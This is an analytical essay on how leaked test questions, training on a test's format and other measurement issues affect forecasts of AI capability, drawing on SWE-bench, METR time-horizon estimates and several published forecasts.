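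*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, as saying that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Yudkowsky argued that the earlier successes might have involved famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, whereas nobody chose this one after seeing the result. That is a good answer to the worry about selection, but people had named the problem as a sign of danger, not of reasoning.

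Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, changed his mind most clearly. In March 2025, he gave three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not write number theory papers on its own good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced its ten earlier results, although no AI had yet met the condition.

Litt had thought that models lacked some abilities that mathematicians need. He explained in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (2026) that some of these turned out to be easier to acquire than he expected, and others turned out to be unnecessary because the models' vast knowledge could make up for them. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but he found that the models did high-quality work in only "a fairly small sliver" of what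 mathematicians do. We would expect this uneven performance if the models had learned many separate skills, although a general method that works best where ideas are easy to check could also produce it.

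## How claims about reasoning enter capability forecasts

Litt's bet was a forecast that depended on a view about what models lack. Most forecasters instead plot past test scores against dates and extend the line, so anything that inflates the scores can also distort the forecast.

### Correcting a trend for leaked questions

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's February 2026 audit. OpenAI says tracking and forecasting this kind of ability is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. An error in the trend could therefore affect safety decisions.

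A score on a leaked test is the score the model would have had without the leak (its clean score) plus the exposure effect. Over any period, therefore,

observed gain = clean gain + change in the exposure effect.

The table applies this to the six-point rise, using invented exposure effects. The last column assumes that the clean score keeps rising at the same pace.

| Exposure effect (points) | Clean score | Clean gain | Months until the clean score reaches 90% |
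|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 8 → 8 | 66.9% → 72.9% | 6 points | 17 |
| Growing: 8 → 11 | 66.9% → 69.9% | 3 points | 40 |
| Shrinking: 8 → 5 | 66.9% → 75.9% | 9 points | 9 |

A constant effect makes every model look better than it is but doesn't change the trend. If the effect grows by three points, the real gain is half the measured gain, and the forecast wait more than doubles.

The exposure effect could easily shrink, because a leak can only help with tasks that the model would otherwise fail, and better models fail fewer. Suppose leaks let models pass 24% of the tasks they would have failed. Over the six months, the exposure effect falls from about 8 points to about 6, and the clean gain is about 8 points, so the published scores understate progress.

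OpenAI says that gains on SWE-bench Verified "increasingly" reflect exposure, which implies that the effect is growing. But it tested three models of roughly the same generation, so its results can't show a change over time. The estimates by Wu and colleagues suggest the opposite, since the drop they attributed to contamination shrank between 2023 and 2025. Correcting the trend would require measuring the exposure effect at two dates, which nobody seems to have done.

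Developers can avoid leaks by replacing a test's questions regularly, but Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to track progress. If a model scores 75% on this year's questions and its predecessor scored 70% on last year's, the gain may come from easier questions.

### Training for a type of test

Test scores can mislead forecasters even if no test questions leak into the training data. Developers may train a model on questions in the format of a popular test, or choose pretraining data that raises scores on it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it cheating.

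They compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. To separate the effect of newer training practices from the effect of more computation, they fitted each test's accuracy A with

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

C is the computation used in pretraining, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. c is the value of log C at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing, and α is how fast it rises after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

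The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare the models for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare them for GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. By their measure of progress per unit of computation, the improvement since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its previous size.

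Memorized questions don't seem to explain the newer models' lead. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored whichever answer each model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC-Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so the newer models must have been better at the multiple-choice format.

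The GSM8K result is more ambiguous. Working through 600,000 problems probably teaches some mathematics, so the adjustment may also remove real skill that newer models gained from better data. Adjusted scores are a better guide for forecasting performance, except on work that developers will keep preparing their models for, where unadjusted scores are better.

Giving the models equal practice also made the trend easier to extrapolate. The older models scored near chance on MMLU until pretraining used about 10²² operations, then improved quickly. With 64,000 practice examples, they began improving at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so forecasters could have seen the trend in much smaller models.

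Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 tests. They measured how similarly the tests ranked the models, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76 when every model was trained for each test before taking it. Ignoring ties, two tests then put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. Much of what looked like specialization therefore came from differences in how well the models had been prepared for the tests, at least among models with up to 14 billion parameters and on mostly multiple-choice tests.

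A separate group found a similar pattern in models trained to reason. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other teams had trained further, which had a reported average lead of 27 points. The lead almost disappeared after Wang and Heckel gave every model some reinforcement learning, first on one solved example and then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding each model for agreeing with its own most common answer.

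The original model received almost no correct answers, so it must already have had most of the ability that the further training seemed to add. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception: it had learned from a much stronger model's solutions and kept its lead. Familiarity therefore doesn't explain all gains from post-training. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the frontier models of 2026, which outsiders can't retrain.

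### Progress where training data are scarce

Forecasters also have to decide whether gains in programming and mathematics will spread to other work. They may assume that a model does well in a field only if its training included many examples from that field. Progress in a new field would then have to wait until someone collects examples or builds training environments, which pair tasks with a way to check the results. But if models learn procedures that apply across fields, training in a few fields should also raise performance in others.

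Building separate training tasks for every field would take a lot of work. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a set of 1,535 training tasks, which its developers checked for overlap with 3,251 test items. If each of 200 occupations needed a set that size, developers would have to build about 307,000 tasks.

Training data that matches the target task clearly helps. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found this by comparing datasets, using models with seven billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, and repeated its main comparisons with ten times as much text. Both assumptions predict that relevant data will help, but they differ on how well models will do in a field without it.

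The best evidence on how progress compares across fields comes from time horizons, a measure introduced by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential growth in software and other fields, but from very different levels. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every 131 days, METR's estimate for software since 2023, that gap amounts to a delay of about two years.

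We would expect similar growth rates if procedures transfer. We would also expect them if developers were building training data for all these fields at once, and outsiders can't see whether developers were doing that.

Deliberately unusual tasks are a better test because developers are less likely to have prepared for them. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates models' time horizons on unusual machine-learning problems. The estimates rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling roughly every five months. This growth is hard to explain if models need examples of each kind of problem. However, these are still machine-learning problems, and developers have plenty of data from that field and strong reasons to train on it.

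Work that needs judgement has lagged behind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest tests in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

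The lag is consistent with performance depending on what the training data covers, since reinforcement learning is hard to apply where no program can check the result. The improvement suggests some transfer, or developers may have found ways to train for judgement too. A developer could help settle this by publishing when it began training for each kind of work. If scores were already rising just as fast before that date, the gains must have come from something other than that training.

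### Forecasts of AI doing AI research

If AI systems could do AI research, they might speed up their own development, so many forecasters concentrate on this possibility. METR's time horizons are their most common starting point. METR fits each model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t with a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The horizon h is the task length t at which the probability of success is one half, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Forecasters then plot h against the models' release dates and extend the line.

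METR guards against leaks mainly by keeping tasks private. 4o4 AI's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of a METR note, reports that about 15% of the tasks are public and that leaving them out usually has little effect on time horizons. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, although its high scores on the public tasks appeared legitimate. A 40% fall is about three-quarters of a doubling, so at 131 days per doubling it would delay a forecast by about three months.

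As with leaked questions, an error distorts the trend most if it affects newer models more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged. By contrast, correcting a mistake described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, which made growth look slower.

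New tasks can change the trend as well. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15 for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different range of difficulty. Even with a fixed set of tasks, the same proportional increase in the horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

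A more basic problem is that METR's tasks are scored automatically, which Transformer's *Against the METR graph* gives as one reason for calling them unrealistic. METR adds that developers can turn anything a program can grade into a training environment, so its tests tend to resemble what models have practised. It has also found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the plot measures exactly what the labs are focusing on and is therefore unlikely to generalize. It also notes that only 14 of METR's tasks would take a person between one and four hours, the range that mattered in 2025. A reply to the post cites the six-year trend and similar trends in other datasets.

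The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, builds on the same measurements. Its model allows each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 130 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite within 1,300 days. If each takes 5% less, this happens within 2,600 days. If every doubling takes 130 days, the horizon never becomes infinite. Little data is available to choose among these cases. According to METR, changing how much faster each doubling gets can move the forecast arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. A growing exposure effect would make doublings look shorter than they are, so it could cause a large error in such forecasts.

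Epoch AI handled leaks differently when it tested whether models could invent a training method. The test is closer to research than a programming exercise is, but one method is not enough to show a trend.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the most weight to work that is hard to check. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They also argue that people and organizations will limit the speed of AI's effects more than capability will. Test questions leaking into training data therefore matter less to their forecast than to one that extrapolates from test scores. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

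METR also tried to measure directly how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), gives METR's central estimate as roughly twice the earlier rate of progress, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

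EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that one part of the assessment is a 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores, and that METR considers the cause uncertain. Estimates of acceleration are especially sensitive to exposure and preparation. In an invented example, scores rise by 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, and preparation for the tests accounts for 1 point of the first gain and 4 of the second. The remaining gains are 9 and 15 points, so real progress sped up by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 1.9.

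### Why a forecast may not need a verdict on reasoning

Most of these forecasts predict whether models will succeed at tasks they haven't seen. We can predict whether a model will solve next year's slope exercises from its results on fresh slope exercises alone, without knowing whether it uses a general method or a template. Similarly, a model that completes 70% of new, private research tasks is equally useful for tasks of that kind whether it has one general procedure or a thousand narrow ones.

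How a model succeeds on tests matters when a forecaster uses the results to predict its performance on a different kind of work. For instance, a forecaster might use results on programming tasks to predict how well a model would choose a research direction. This would be reasonable if the model completed the programming tasks using a general procedure rather than a collection of narrow skills. But the forecaster can often test the new kind of work directly, as METR did with evaluation design, without first settling whether models reason.

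Direct tests are harder for tasks that take months. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects of that length involve other people. Someone who forecasts that AI will complete such projects still has to assume that abilities transfer from one kind of work to another. Evidence about whether models use shortcuts or transferable procedures is useful for judging that assumption, even if nobody agrees on what counts as reasoning.

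### How past forecasts fared

*AI 2027* implied a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025. That month, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the best model had reached about 75%. Any leaks of benchmark tasks into training data would have inflated that score, making the real shortfall larger. But the target was also a poor one, because OpenAI later found faulty tasks that may have made 85% unreachable without leaked answers.

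Other expectations of a jump in 2025 were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that a time horizon of eight hours might arrive by that August. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Another commenter on tdo's post doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in December, reached about twice GPT-5's horizon.

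Simple extrapolation, however, underestimated how fast horizons would grow. METR's original trend of one doubling every seven months implied growth of about 2.4 times in the nine months after its publication in March 2025, but METR later estimated the actual growth at about six times. The trend also implied a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 recent models could complete tasks of about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continues, horizons will reach a working month in mid-2027.

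Forecasts from early 2026 made the same mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra wrote that forecasts about software engineering made on January 14 already felt much too conservative a month later. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year.

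Few people turned the claim that models only match patterns into a dated forecast. Litt has conceded a bet that was one of the clearest forecasts based on models lacking an ability. Narrower predictions have been more accurate. For example, the weak results on judgement support Marcus's prediction that verification would help most in mathematics. *How to game the METR plot* was partly right for the same reason, though time horizons also kept growing on longer tasks and on WeirdML's unusual tasks.

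These forecasts are a small sample, and people are more likely to publicize a striking miss than a dull success. Still, sceptics did better when they named a kind of work and explained why training for it would be difficult than when they predicted a general limit. Forecasters who extended trends were usually right about the direction of progress but often wrong about its speed. Leaked test questions explain little of that error, because leaks would have led them to expect too much progress, and from 2025 onwards they mostly expected too little.
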